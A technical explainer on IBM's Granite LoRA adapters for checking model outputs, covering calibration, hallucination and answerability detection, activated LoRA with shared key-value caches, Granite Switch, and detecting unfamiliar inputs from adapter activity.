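Here hₙ is the base model's internal representation of question n, and ψ is a small network that turns it into a positive number. Shen and colleagues train ψ on many labelled tasks to minimise NLL at temperature T, with a mild penalty that favours temperatures near 1. For a new task, they average ψ's outputs over its unlabelled questions.

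Free-text answers need an extra step because the same answer can have many wordings. The program gives the model its own answer and prompts it to reply "Yes" if the answer is correct or "No" if it is not. In training, the label is "Yes" if the answer is similar enough to the reference answer. If the logit for "Yes" is 2.2 higher than the logit for "No", the uncalibrated confidence is 0.90, and with T = 2 it falls to 0.75.

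The uncertainty adapter would then learn to output 75% for that answer, whether or not it was right. Danilevsky and colleagues used 20 public datasets for calibration and fine-tuning, including trivia, school science and medical exam questions. In the sample code on IBM Research's model card for the adapter, *Granite 3.2 8B Instruct*, the adapter outputs a single digit d, which the program converts to 5 + 10d percent. The adapter can also give a score before the model answers, so a program could send hard questions to a larger model.

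Imitating this calibrator should improve calibration more than error detection. With only two options, temperature scaling doesn't change how answers rank within a task, so the adapter's labels rank them as the base model's "Yes" probabilities do, apart from rounding. Ranking could still improve across tasks, since each task has its own temperature. Danilevsky and colleagues do not report AUROC, so neither expectation has a direct test.

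On MMLU's exam questions, which were kept out of training, the average expected calibration error (ECE) was 6.4% with the adapter and 20% for the base model. The adapter's worst subject had an ECE of 10%, compared with 60% for the base model's worst.

Danilevsky and colleagues note that the 6.4% error is smaller than the ten-point gap between the adapter's output levels. However, rounding a perfectly calibrated score to the nearest level moves it by at most five points, so rounding alone can't account for all of it. Some of the rest is probably sampling noise. An MMLU subject has about 250 questions on average, and with a few dozen answers at each confidence level, even a perfectly calibrated score would appear several points off.

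The results don't show how much of the improvement a single temperature would have given. Shen and colleagues made that comparison on MMLU with an older model, LLaMA-2-Chat 7B.

| Method | Labels used | Average ECE |
|---|---|---|
| No calibration | None | 26.0% |
| One shared temperature | Other 56 subjects | 11.9% |
| Thermometer | Other 56 subjects | 7.8% |
| Separate temperature for each subject | The test subject itself | 6.2% |

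The shared temperature gave about 77% of Thermometer's improvement. On free-text questions the two were almost equal: the shared temperature reduced ECE from 12.7% to 7.1%, and Thermometer reduced it to 6.5%. Thermometer is most useful when labels are scarce, since it beat ordinary temperature scaling when fewer than about 30 labelled examples from the new task were available.

The baseline for the Granite adapter is also unclear. Danilevsky and colleagues do not explain how they measured the base model's confidence. They report that it averages 89% accuracy on MMLU. It would then be wrong 11% of the time, so overconfidence could explain at most 11 of the 20 points of ECE, and underconfidence would have to explain the rest. That is possible, but an error in the accuracy figure seems more likely.

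IBM Research described the adapter as experimental and recommended against using it in real deployments. The adapter also applies only to answers from Granite 3.2 8B, because a score learned from one model's mistakes is a poor predictor of another's.

### Unsupported answers and unanswerable questions

For the hallucination adapter, IBM generated multi-turn conversations from three public datasets. Another model labelled each sentence using natural language inference, judging whether one text follows from another. Danilevsky and colleagues tested the adapter on the question-answering part of RAGTruth, a benchmark of answers marked for hallucinations. They counted an answer as hallucinated if any sentence had a faithfulness score below 0.1.

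| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, prompted | 18.8 | 84.4 | 30.8 |
| LMvLM, in which one model questions another | 18.7 | 76.9 | 30.1 |
| SelfCheckGPT, which compares several sampled answers | 35.0 | 58.0 | 43.7 |
| GPT-4-turbo, prompted | 33.2 | 90.6 | 45.6 |
| Llama-2-13B, fine-tuned | 61.6 | 76.3 | 68.2 |
| Hallucination adapter | 67.6 | 77.4 | 72.2 |

The adapter has the best F1, though about a third of the answers it flags are not hallucinated, and it misses almost a quarter of those that are. The most informative comparison is with the fine-tuned Llama, which the adapter beats by four points with a smaller base model, a good result for rank 8. But Danilevsky and colleagues copied the baseline figures from the 2024 RAGTruth paper, and those baselines use language models from 2023 or earlier. A current model with a good prompt might do much better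 than GPT-4-turbo, especially on precision.

The answerability adapter was trained on conversations about government documents from MT-RAG, a multi-turn RAG benchmark. Mixtral, another language model, checked the labels and removed doubtful examples. Danilevsky and colleagues tested the adapter on MT-RAG and on SQuADRun, a 2018 set of single questions about short passages. The table gives F1 averaged over the two classes, then recall on unanswerable questions, both in percent.

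| Classifier | SQuADRun | MT-RAG |
|---|---|---|
| BigBird with an added classifier | 46.8 / 68.5 | 69.6 / 77.6 |
| LLaMA 2-7B | 71.8 / 71.0 | 87.1 / 89.4 |
| Answerability adapter | 77.4 / 68.0 | 86.1 / 89.3 |

These baselines are also old, with BigBird dating from 2020 and Llama 2 from 2023, yet Llama 2 slightly outperforms the adapter on MT-RAG. That test may be easier for the adapter than it looks, because the adapter was trained on documents from the same benchmark.

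The most realistic test used the five passages a search engine found for each MT-RAG question. The base model alone almost never declined to answer. Adding the answerability check raised F1 on unanswerable questions from 14% to 47%, and recall from 8% to 37%. But recall on answerable questions fell from 97% to 88%, so the system refused about one in eight answerable questions.

The adapter's recall on unanswerable questions is 89% in one MT-RAG test and 37% in another. Danilevsky and colleagues don't discuss the difference. A likely reason is that a search engine returns passages on the right topic, which makes a missing fact harder to notice. In practice, such an adapter's recall will probably be closer to the lower figure.

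### Combining query rewriting with the answerability check

In a conversation, the latest question often depends on earlier ones. After discussing who runs Apple, a user might type "and for Microsoft?", which is a poor search query. The query rewriting adapter, which has rank 32, turns it into "Who is the CEO of Microsoft?" With five passages retrieved per search, rewriting raised recall of the relevant passages from 49% to 56%. For questions that depended on earlier turns, recall rose from 26% to 44%.

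Danilevsky and colleagues compared four versions of a RAG system, which they call flows. One used neither adapter, one used only query rewriting, one used only the answerability check, and one used both. Rewriting affects only the search, since the base model still receives the user's original question. If the answerability check returns "unanswerable", the program skips generation and returns "I don't know the answer."

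They scored faithfulness with RAGAS, a tool that uses a language model to estimate how much of an answer the passages support. They also defined a joint score that gives 1 for refusing an unanswerable question, the faithfulness score for answering an answerable one, and 0 otherwise. Five invented questions show how the score works.

| Question | Answerable? | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|---|
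| 1 | Yes | Answered, 0.8 | Answered, 0.8 |
| 2 | Yes | Answered, 0.9 | Answered, 0.9 |
| 3 | Yes | Answered, 0.6 | Refused, 0 |
| 4 | No | Answered, 0 | Refused, 1 |
| 5 | No | Answered, 0 | Answered, 0 |
| Joint score | | 0.46 | 0.54 |

The check improves the joint score even though it loses one answer and misses one unanswerable question. But mean faithfulness over the three answerable questions, which gives no credit for question 4, falls from 0.77 to 0.57 because the refusal counts as zero.

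The published results follow the same pattern. The table gives the scores out of 100, with approximate counts. Danilevsky and colleagues report how many answerable questions each flow answered. The other counts follow from their F1 scores if the test used all 842 MT-RAG questions.

| Flow | Answerable questions answered | Unanswerable questions refused | Faithfulness | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
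| Neither | 505 of 520 | 25 of 322 | 75 | 50 |
| Query rewriting | 578 of 590 | 17 of 252 | 78 | 57 |
| Answerability check | 455 of 520 | 119 of 322 | 70 | 57 |
| Both | 530 of 590 | 83 of 252 | 73 | 61 |

Query rewriting ranks first on faithfulness alone, and the flow with neither adapter ranks second, ahead of both flows that use the check. On the joint score, the combined flow ranks first and the flow with neither adapter ranks last. The joint score is the better guide here because a system that answers everything should be penalized for answering questions it has no basis for.

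The published figures are consistent only if refusals of answerable questions score zero for faithfulness, as in the invented example. Among the answers given, the check raises faithfulness slightly, from about 77 to 80 without rewriting and from about 80 to 81 with it.

Each adapter adds seven points by itself, but together they add only 11. Rewriting finds better passages, which makes about 70 more questions answerable and leaves fewer unanswerable ones for the check to catch. The check adds about 94 correct refusals and loses 50 good answers without rewriting, compared with 66 and 48 with it. The check is therefore less valuable when the search works well, and it might not be worth using with a very good search engine.

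Whether these trade-offs are worthwhile depends on the application. A company answering legal questions might accept even more refusals, while one running a shopping assistant might prefer fewer. The joint score gives a refusal slightly more credit than a typical good answer, and a system that refused every question would score 38. Even the best flow answers about two thirds of the unanswerable questions.

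Only the answerability adapter handles failure. Query rewriting improves the search and runs before the program decides whether to refuse. The experiment is good evidence that a checking adapter can work alongside a separately trained task adapter, but the program never had to reconcile two judgments about the same answer.

### Contradictory verdicts

Danilevsky and colleagues warn that some combinations may produce "puzzling outcomes". For example, the uncertainty adapter might give an answer a high certainty score while the hallucination adapter gives it a low faithfulness score. The answerability adapter might classify a question as unanswerable, and the citation adapter might still find plenty of support for the answer. They recommend caution and add that every extra adapter makes a system harder to test and interpret.

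Both adapters can be right when certainty is high and faithfulness is low. Certainty estimates whether an answer is correct, based on both the documents and the model's own knowledge, while faithfulness measures only whether the documents support the answer. If a user asks for Australia's capital and the search returns a report on Australian trade, "Canberra" is correct but unsupported. In the opposite case, where faithfulness is high and certainty is low, the answer might accurately repeat a passage that is out of date.

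An unanswerable question with a well-supported answer is more suspicious, since both verdicts concern the same passages. Even so, an answer can repeat a passage accurately without addressing the question. A program therefore needs a rule based on what the application promises its users. For an assistant that should answer only from its documents, a reasonable rule might be:

| Question answerable? | Answer faithful? | Certainty | Likely explanation | Action |
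|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | High | The passages support the answer | Show it |
| Yes | Yes | Low | The passage may be wrong, or the answer may miss the point | Show it with the passage and a warning |
| Yes | No | High | The model answered from memory | Generate again, then refuse |
| Yes | No | Low | The model guessed | Generate again, then refuse |
| No | Yes | Either | The answer misses the question, or the answerability verdict is wrong | Search again |
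| No | No | Either | The documents don't contain the answer | Refuse |

A general assistant could treat the third row differently and show the answer with a note that the documents do not support it.

The program should also check for refusals before checking certainty. IBM Research notes that "I don't know" may get a very low certainty score because, even when it is the right response, it isn't a correct answer to the question. A program that regenerated every low-certainty answer would discard good refusals until the model made something up.

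Filtering answers with one adapter can make another adapter's calibration inaccurate. Suppose 100 answers each get a certainty score of 75%, and 75 of them are right. The hallucination check then removes 15 wrong answers and five right ones. Of the 80 that remain, 70 are right, or 87.5%, but the program still displays 75%. The developer would need to recalibrate the score on answers that have passed the other checks.

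Combining checks also increases false alarms. The answerability check wrongly rejects 12% of answerable questions. If one answer in five contains a hallucination, the hallucination adapter's precision and recall imply that it rejects about 9% of good answers. Requiring an answer to pass both checks would then lose about 20% of good answers if the adapters' errors are independent, and as little as 12% if they reject the same answers. However, adapters that reject the same good answers probably also miss many of the same bad ones. Some overlap seems likely because all three adapters share one base model.

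A joint test could measure this overlap on answers that people have labelled separately for correctness and for support in the documents. With enough labelled answers, a developer could also replace the hand-written rule with a small classifier that takes the verdicts as inputs. Danilevsky and colleagues did not try either approach.

### The 2026 Granite Libraries

IBM has since expanded the collection. In the sister paper *Activated LoRA* (2025), IBM researchers retrained the same adapters in a form that is faster to switch on during a conversation. IBM Research's *Building AI more like software* introduces three libraries for the newer Granite 4.1 models, covering RAG, general checks such as certainty, and safety. It reports one accuracy result, for an adapter that checks whether an answer meets stated requirements. On IFEval, an instruction-following benchmark, the 3-billion-parameter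 model scored 51% balanced accuracy when prompted without the adapter and 84% with it. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on answers that meet the requirements and on answers that don't, so guessing scores 50%.

The post also compares the speed of two versions of a multi-step RAG system, but not their accuracy. According to the IBM model card that antonpuz reposted as *Granite Switch 4.1 3B Preview*, developers can build the 12 adapters independently and combine them "without accuracy loss". The card has no figures to support this. The argument is that no adapter can alter the internal signals another reads, so each should be as accurate when used together as it is alone. That seems sound, but the adapters could still make the same mistakes or give conflicting verdicts.

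IBM now presents the adapters as a safeguard for applications. At a July 2026 workshop, *Reliable and Efficient LLM Outputs with Mellea + Granite OSS Libraries*, Ludwig, Ng and colleagues taught developers to check a model's output with them before it reaches the user. An online demo, *Granite Switch 4.1 8B*, runs up to three checks on the same answer. The model writes a draft without seeing the user's requirement, and the requirement adapter judges whether the draft meets it. The program asks for new drafts until one passes or it runs out of attempts. The uncertainty and safety adapters then judge the final answer. The demo displays their verdicts separately and has no rule for resolving disagreements.

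Retrying until a draft passes also makes the checker's mistakes more important. Suppose the requirement adapter passes 84% of good drafts and 16% of bad ones, which would match its balanced accuracy. If half of all drafts are good, 84% of those that pass are good. If the requirement is hard and only one draft in ten is good, that share falls to 37%. A second checker could remove some of the bad drafts that pass. How many it removes depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first, which IBM's 2026 materials do not report.

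## Switching adapters during a conversation

When a program runs three checking adapters on one answer, all three need the same conversation and retrieved passages, often thousands of words. The base model has already processed that text to write the answer, but ordinary LoRA adapters can't reuse the results. The program therefore has to process the text again for each adapter, which can take far longer than writing a one-word verdict.

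### The key-value cache

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and writes one token at a time. In each attention layer, it multiplies the internal signals xᵢ for token i by three weight matrices. This gives a query qᵢ = W_Q xᵢ, a key kᵢ = W_K xᵢ and a value vᵢ = W_V xᵢ. The layer's output for token t is a weighted average of the values so far:

outputₜ = Σᵢ sₜᵢ vᵢ, where sₜᵢ is proportional to exp(qₜ · kᵢ / √d)

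The sum runs over all tokens up to t, and d is the length of a key. A token therefore takes most from the earlier tokens whose keys best match its query.

A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the program can store them in a key-value cache and compute new ones only for each new token. Filling the cache for a user's text is called prefill. Rajput (2026), in *Shared-Prefix KV Reuse Across Standard LoRA Adapters*, tested a small model with 1.7 billion parameters on a text of 8,192 tokens. The cache took up 940 megabytes and prefill took 413 milliseconds.

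An ordinary adapter that replaces W_K with W_K + BA changes the key of every token. With single numbers in place of matrices and vectors, if W_K = 2, BA = 0.1 and the input x = 3, the key is 6 in the base model and 6.3 with the adapter. Correcting this layer's cached keys would not be enough, because the adapter also changes the layer's output, which gives the next layer a different input and therefore different keys and values. Even an adapter that changed only the queries would make the cache wrong from the second layer onwards.

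### Changing the weights partway through the text

*Activated LoRA*, by Greenewald and colleagues at IBM, avoids this by leaving the adapter off until a chosen position t in the text. For the keys,

kᵢ = W_K xᵢ for i < t, and kᵢ = (W_K + BA)xᵢ for i ≥ t

and the same rule applies to queries and values, each with its own A and B. Training follows the rule too, so the adapter learns to work with a context that only the base model has processed.

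The keys and values before t are then exactly those of the base model. In the first layer, the tokens before t have the same inputs and the same weights as in the base model, and they draw on nothing after t. Their outputs must therefore be the same, which means that the second layer also receives the same inputs, and so on through the network. (Rounding can still cause small differences in practice. When Rajput rebuilt an adapter's own cache and reused it, 3 of 120 answers changed between right and wrong.)

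The program turns an adapter on with a short invocation sequence. The uncertainty adapter's sequence is four tokens long and contains the word "certainty". The weights change one token after the sequence starts, so the adapter can gather information over a few tokens before producing a verdict.

A checker can reuse the cache from the base model's answer, and the base model can reuse the cache from a checker that examined the user's question first. Several checkers can also share one cache. The cache for text that an adapter writes cannot be shared this way, because the adapter's changed weights produced those keys and values. If the base model needs a checker's verdict as input, the program must process those few tokens again.

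### Costs in theory and in measured time

Suppose N adapters share C cached tokens, and each must process another M tokens. Greenewald and colleagues show that the work before the first output token grows as N(C + M)² with ordinary LoRA and as NCM with activated LoRA, when M is much smaller than C. With five checkers, 10,000 cached tokens and 20 new ones, this gives:

| | Ordinary LoRA | Activated LoRA |
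|---|---|---|
| Units of work | 5 × 10,020² = 502 million | 5 × 10,000 × 20 = 1 million |
| Extra tokens in the cache | 5 × 10,020 = 50,100 | 5 × 20 = 100 |

The units leave out constant factors such as the number of layers, so only the ratio of about 500 is meaningful.

The measured speedup was much smaller. Greenewald and colleagues timed seven models with up to 14 billion parameters. The base model generated a 256-token answer, and then one or five checkers each generated 16 tokens. With activated adapters, the checking step was 2 to 7 times faster for 250-token prompts and over 20 times faster for most models on the longest prompts. The largest speedup was 35 times.

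One reason is that the formulas only cover the time up to the first output token. Both kinds of adapter then generate their verdicts one token at a time, at about the same speed. Processing 20 tokens also takes much more than a five-hundredth of the time needed for 10,000, because the processor must load all the model's weights in both cases. In Rajput's timings, when an adapter reused the cache for all but the last token of its prompt, the first output token took 30 milliseconds, whether the prompt had 655 tokens or 8,192. Without reuse, it took 38 and 486 milliseconds respectively. On the longer prompt, reuse cut the number of tokens to process about 8,000-fold but the time only 16-fold.

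In a hypothetical example, an ordinary adapter takes 1,000 milliseconds to process the conversation and an activated one takes 2, a ratio of 500. If both then take 28 milliseconds to write 16 tokens, the checking step takes 1,028 milliseconds with the ordinary adapter and 30 with the activated one, so the ratio falls to 34. At the same writing speed, the base model's 256-token answer takes 448 milliseconds, and including it lowers the ratio for the whole pipeline to 3.1. With five checkers run one after another, that ratio would rise to 9.3, so a program with many checkers gains the most.

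### Accuracy

Greenewald and colleagues retrained several of IBM's adapters for Granite 3.2 8B in activated form, using the original data. The table compares them with the ordinary versions.

| Adapter and measure | Ordinary LoRA | Activated LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty, mean error in levels | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Answerability, F1 on SQuADRun | 77.4% | 82.2% |
| Answerability, F1 on MT-RAG | 86.1% | 86.2% |
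| Query rewriting, relevant passages found in top five | 56% | 54% |
| Jailbreak detection, true positive rate | 0.898 | 0.863 |
| Jailbreak detection, false positive rate | 0.011 | 0.013 |

For the uncertainty adapter, an error of 0.49 levels is about five percentage points. This error is the distance from the calibrator's score, so it shows only that the activated version imitates the calibrator equally well. Comparing ECE on questions with known answers would provide stronger evidence.

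The largest loss is in detecting jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety rules. The share of jailbreaks missed rises by about a third, from 10.2% to 13.7%, though Greenewald and colleagues describe the difference as very small. The reported accuracies imply that about half of the 3,282 test prompts were jailbreaks. With that many, the choice of test prompts alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 3.5 points, but variation between training runs still could. The activated answerability adapter gained almost five points on SQuADRun, and since activation only restricts what an adapter can do, that gain probably reflects such variation. A developer who relies on the jailbreak check should want several training runs of each version, which would settle the question.

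Greenewald and colleagues also compared ordinary LoRA with activated LoRA on seven benchmark tasks, using four base models. Ordinary LoRA was better by 0.6 points on average, and the median difference was zero. They found no significant difference, but the individual results vary so much that the true average difference could be five points in either direction. On a task that required rewriting Hindi sentences, Llama 3.1 8B scored 86% with ordinary LoRA and 35% with activated LoRA. Mostly because of this task, ordinary LoRA was ahead by an average of 5.4 points on the tasks with free-form answers. Activated LoRA was ahead by 3.1 points on the multiple-choice tasks, which are more relevant here because checking adapters mostly return short verdicts from a fixed list.

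Activated adapters sometimes need a higher rank than ordinary ones. An ordinary adapter trained to detect jailbreaks can change how the model represents every word of the prompt. It could learn to add a signal to the values of suspicious phrases that later queries could easily pick up. An activated adapter can't alter the prompt's keys and values, so it has to learn queries that find the same information in the form the base model left it. That may require more directions than a low rank allows. This explanation is an intuition rather than a measured result. Rank 32 was enough in most of IBM's cases, and none of the experiments went higher.

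### Reusing the cache with ordinary adapters

Rajput tested what happens when ordinary adapters use the base model's cache, even though it is the wrong one for them. The test used a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and two rank-16 adapters, one for school mathematics problems and one for finding answers in passages. Only the last token of the prompt and the answer itself went through the adapter. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for mathematics and F1 for finding answers.

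| Task and prompt length | No adapter | Adapter, own cache | Adapter, base model's cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, about 655 tokens | 8.4 | 54.4 | 49.8 |
| Answers from passages, 2,048 tokens | 42.7 | 69.4 | 62.8 |
| Answers from passages, 8,192 tokens | 43.3 | 72.5 | 67.9 |

The adapters kept most of their benefit, which is surprising because they were never trained to use the base model's cache. Their losses of about five to seven points are still larger than most of the losses in IBM's comparison. The size of these losses is uncertain, since a second mathematics adapter trained from a different random seed lost only 0.8 points. Reusing the cache also made the mathematics answers longer, so a complete answer took 3.1 seconds instead of 2.8 even though it started sooner. An adapter trained to use the base model's cache should do better, but there is no good direct test of this.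 Rajput also trained an activated adapter and got a low score, but did not confirm that the activation worked as intended.

Other researchers divide the cache into two parts. The adapted value is W_V x + B(Ax), and Ax contains only r numbers. *ForkKV* (2026) notes that with 1,024 outputs and rank 16, Ax takes 1/64 of the space of W_V x. A program can store one copy of W_V x for all adapters and a separate Ax for each.

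This sharing is approximate, because the adapters change x after the first layer. In *LRAgent*, Jeon, Ha and Kim (2026) compared caches from adapters trained for planning, using tools and revising answers. With Llama-3.1-8B, the large parts had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 between adapters, while the adapters' own contributions were almost unrelated, at 0.05. Sharing the large parts and keeping the adapters' contributions separate therefore loses little. But it mainly saves memory, since each adapter still has to process the whole text to obtain its own Ax.

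Jeon and colleagues also save computation by giving all the adapters the same A, so that they can share Ax. They report accuracy close to that of separate caches. Averaging two adapters' B matrices is also exact when the adapters share A, so adapters built this way would suit both merging and switching. *LiveLoRA* (2026), which deals with updating one adapter during a session, lists activated LoRA among the methods that keep a cache reusable by restricting activation or training. That restriction seems reasonable in exchange for an exact cache when a program calls a checker briefly at the end of a long text.

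### Serving many adapters at once

The savings also depend on the program that runs the model. vLLM, a widely used open-source serving engine, divides the cache into blocks of tokens and identifies each block by a hash computed from its tokens, the previous block's hash and the name of the adapter in use. When a new request produces a hash already in memory, vLLM reuses that block. Including the adapter's name prevents one adapter from using another's cache. This is correct for ordinary LoRA but would prevent all sharing with activated LoRA.

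*Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA* (Li, Greenewald and colleagues, December 2025) describes a modified version of vLLM that leaves the adapter's name out of the hash for blocks before the activation point, so the base model and all activated adapters produce matching hashes. If some of the earlier text is missing from the cache, the engine computes it with a mask that applies the adapter only after the activation point. One batch can contain requests with different adapters and activation points.

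The tests covered three models, with 8, 70 and 123 billion parameters, on prompts of up to 65,000 tokens. Each checker wrote 16 tokens. The baseline was ordinary LoRA on unmodified vLLM.

| Part of the checking request | Largest speedup |
|---|---|
| Waiting and prefill together (time to first token) | over 100× |
| Prefill alone | 45× |
| Writing the verdict | 21× |
| Whole request | 58× |

Li and colleagues call the last figure end-to-end latency, but it covers only the checker's request, not the base model's answer. The gains were largest for big models and long prompts. With a 1,024-token prompt, 84% of the checker's input came from the cache, compared with none for ordinary LoRA.

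Much of the improvement comes from shorter queues. With ordinary adapters, long prefills delayed the requests behind them, in some cases starting at prompt lengths of 512 tokens. The base model also had a longer wait when it ran again after five checkers. A single user on an idle server would have no queue to avoid, so they should expect a smaller speedup than these maximums.

The advantage can also shrink on a busy server. In a test with 500 requests arriving at random times, the speedup grew with the arrival rate until the cache was full. The engine then began overwriting blocks that later checkers needed, so it had to recompute them. This happened sooner with longer prompts. An operator would therefore need to limit how many conversations each machine handles.

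Li and colleagues used adapters with random weights and prompts made of random tokens. That is reasonable for timing, because the values don't affect the amount of arithmetic, but the experiment provides no evidence about verdicts. They leave tests on real multi-turn tasks to future work.

### Granite Switch

In May 2026, IBM released Granite Switch, which applies this approach to its Granite 4.1 models. According to the model card that antonpuz reposted, it puts the base model and 12 adapters from IBM's three Granite Libraries into one checkpoint, or saved set of weights.

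Each adapter has its own control token. The calling program chooses an adapter, and a template inserts the matching token into the text. IBM Research explains that an extra attention layer at the start of the network detects the token and gives every position a number showing which adapter should be active there, with 0 for the base model. If the text is three ordinary words followed by the answerability token, the numbers might be 0, 0, 0, 4, and everything after that also gets 4. The other layers then apply adapter 4 only at the positions numbered 4. No more than one adapter is active at any position.

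All 12 adapters share the base model's weights and its cache of the earlier text. Each adapter adds its own A and B matrices, its control token, a description of its input and output formats, and a short stretch of cache while it runs. Two small models that a developer built with the same tool show roughly how many parameters adapters add. One rank-16 adapter raised the total from 352.4 to 355.4 million parameters (0.85%), according to *granite switch 4.0 350m cti*. Three adapters of the same rank raised it by 2.0%, according to barha's *granite switch 4.0 350m demo*. These totals are consistent with about two million parameters per adapter and one million for the switching layer.

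The tool's adapters take up memory and their verdicts take time to generate. Both overheads should be small, but the documentation, generative-computing's *Granite Switch*, goes too far in claiming "no memory or latency overhead". Its published speed test compares two versions of the same pipeline. The version with activated adapters had finished 20 of 32 queries while the version with ordinary adapters was still waiting. This shows a large advantage at one moment but doesn't include total times, although developers can rerun the test themselves.

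A checkpoint can also contain ordinary adapters, but the program then has to process the text again for each one. The two small models above use ordinary adapters.

Packaging adapters together leaves their weights unchanged but can slightly change their input. The notes to *Fix BnB quantization in vLLM* (ItzikVa, 2026), a set of changes to Granite Switch, describe how the developers handled control tokens. An early version hid these tokens from the rest of the network by adding extra numbers to every key and value, which made each cache entry 25% to 50% longer. The developers then tried giving the control token the same initial signals as the ordinary token after it. The network then received the same signals twice in a row, a pattern absent from its training, so they removed the duplicate from the prompt. Because details like these could alter an adapter's verdict, and the scores that barha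 lists come from each adapter running alone, a developer should measure them again in the combined model.

### What isolation guarantees

Switching isolates the adapters from one another completely. If a developer adds a thirteenth adapter, the other 12 still use the same internal signals and produce the same outputs for a given text.

The guarantee covers internal signals but not text, so one adapter can still affect another through what it writes. If the query rewriting adapter produces a bad search query, the search returns poor passages, and the answerability adapter then judges those passages. Similarly, if a program pastes one checker's verdict into the conversation before calling the next checker, the first verdict can influence the second.

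Even when isolated, the uncertainty and hallucination adapters can give contradictory scores for one answer, so the program still needs a rule for that case. Isolation doesn't make their errors independent either, and activation might make them more alike. Ordinary adapters process the passages with their own weights, so two of them can represent the same sentence differently, while two activated adapters both start from the base model's keys and values. If the base model failed to represent a crucial "not" in a passage, both activated adapters might miss it.

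Nobody has tested whether activated checkers miss the same errors more often than ordinary ones do. IBM has already trained both versions of the same checkers, so both could be run on one set of labelled answers to find out.

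## Using adapter activity to spot unfamiliar inputs and choose an adapter

A program can call the answerability adapter whenever a question and its passages arrive. No such event marks a fogged camera lens or a photograph of an animal from a class the network wasn't trained on, so a program that switches adapters by failure source must first detect which failure is present, if any.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions have a rare problem. An adapter raises accuracy on those 50 from 20% to 80%, which is 30 more right answers, but lowers accuracy on the other 950 from 90% to 70%. A perfect selector would turn the adapter on for only those 50 and gain all 30 answers. A selector that is wrong 10% of the time turns it on for 45 of the 50 and gains 27 answers, but also turns it on for 95 ordinary questions and loses 19, for a net gain of 8. If the selector's error rate is e, the net gain is 30(1 − e)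 − 190e, which reaches zero when e is about 13.6%. If the problem were rarer, the selector would have to be more accurate to break even.

Using the wrong adapter can make a model less accurate than using none. *LoRA on the Go* (Lee, Das and colleagues, 2025) tested adapters outside their own domains. On school mathematics problems, a language model had an accuracy of 3.8% without an adapter and 14.6% with a mathematics adapter, but only 2.4% with a medical adapter and 1.4% with a creative writing adapter. *Latent-LoRA* (2026) notes that once all adapters in a library are frozen, results on old tasks can change only if the selector gives weight to a wrong adapter or if blended adapters interfere with each other.

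### Why an adapter's activity carries information

When an adapter stays separate from W, the program already computes Ax and BAx for every input, so reading them takes almost no extra work.

The way A is trained suggests that both depend on how familiar the input is. For one training example, the gradient for A is Bᵀgxᵀ, where g is the gradient at the layer's output. Every row of this matrix is a multiple of x, so plain gradient descent only adds multiples of training inputs to the rows of A. If a new input is perpendicular to all the training inputs, Ax depends only on A's random starting values.

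This argument doesn't apply when A is frozen, as in Zhu and Zhang's image adapters. Ax is then a random projection of the input. If two adapters share A, Ax is the same for both, so only BAx could be used to distinguish them.

Unfamiliar inputs can also produce strong adapter activity. *PVeRA* (2025) presents image adapters that learn a distribution over their outputs. In the last layer, the learned means were lower on an adapter's training dataset than on two other datasets. A detector should therefore learn from examples how active an adapter is on familiar inputs.

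### Detecting questions outside the training domain

Salimbeni, Craighero and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Fine-Tuning*, built such a detector for a medical model. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance exam questions, with rank-16 adapters on two matrices in each of 32 layers. For each question they averaged Ax over the tokens and joined the results from all layers into one list of 32 × 2 × 16 = 2,048 numbers, f. The Mahalanobis distance then measures how unusual the question is:

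D² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

Here μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of f over the training questions. A deviation counts more in directions where the training questions vary little.

The table gives AUROC for distinguishing MedMCQA questions from questions in five MMLU subjects. The scores in the lower two rows subtract a similar distance to a second set of medical questions, which corrects for features that most text shares.

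| Features | Clinical knowledge | Anatomy | Biology | Computer science | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Adapters | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Last layer, corrected | 0.69 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Adapters, corrected | 0.83 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Every method detects law and computer science as unfamiliar. The adapters help with subjects close to medicine, especially when the developer has no second dataset for the correction. But the adapter features come from all 32 layers and the other methods' features from only one, so some of the benefit may come from the extra layers. Passing each layer's signals through an untrained A matrix would show how much of the benefit comes from the adapters' training and how much from the extra layers. The detector may respond to a different exam's style as well as its subject.

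Unfamiliarity was a poor predictor of mistakes. When Salimbeni and colleagues used the adapter distance to identify wrong answers on MedMCQA, the AUROC was 0.53, barely better than guessing. The entropy of the model's answer gave 0.55, and the two combined gave 0.59. These results support Jaeger and colleagues' objection to scoring detectors on how well they recognize inputs from a different source.

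### Boxes around familiar activity

The Mahalanobis distance describes familiar inputs with one ellipse, which fits badly if they form separate groups. Suppose a feature is near 0 for half the training questions and near 10 for the other half. Its mean is 5, so a question with the value 5 looks perfectly typical, although no training question had a value near 5.

Wu, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA-BAM*, instead cluster the training questions' Ax vectors and draw a box around each cluster, using the smallest and largest value of each coordinate. They then widen each box by Δ standard deviations on every side and flag a question as unfamiliar if its Ax vector falls outside all the boxes. The check takes only a few comparisons per box.

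Tight boxes also reject familiar questions that have been reworded, so Wu and colleagues add a loss during fine-tuning that pulls each question's Ax towards that of its paraphrase. They tested a rank-32 adapter for a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, again with MedMCQA as the familiar domain and 100 questions from each MMLU subject. The table gives the percentage of questions flagged, so the first column of figures shows false alarms.

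| Training and detector | Reworded medical | Anatomy | Biology | Nutrition | Law | Computer science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, boxes with Δ = 1 | 9 | 22 | 34 | 39 | 55 | 54 |
| Ordinary, Mahalanobis | 6 | 24 | 52 | 35 | 81 | 97 |
| Paraphrase loss, boxes | 3 | 55 | 58 | 91 | 95 | 84 |
| Paraphrase loss, Mahalanobis | 7 | 25 | 49 | 35 | 96 | 77 |

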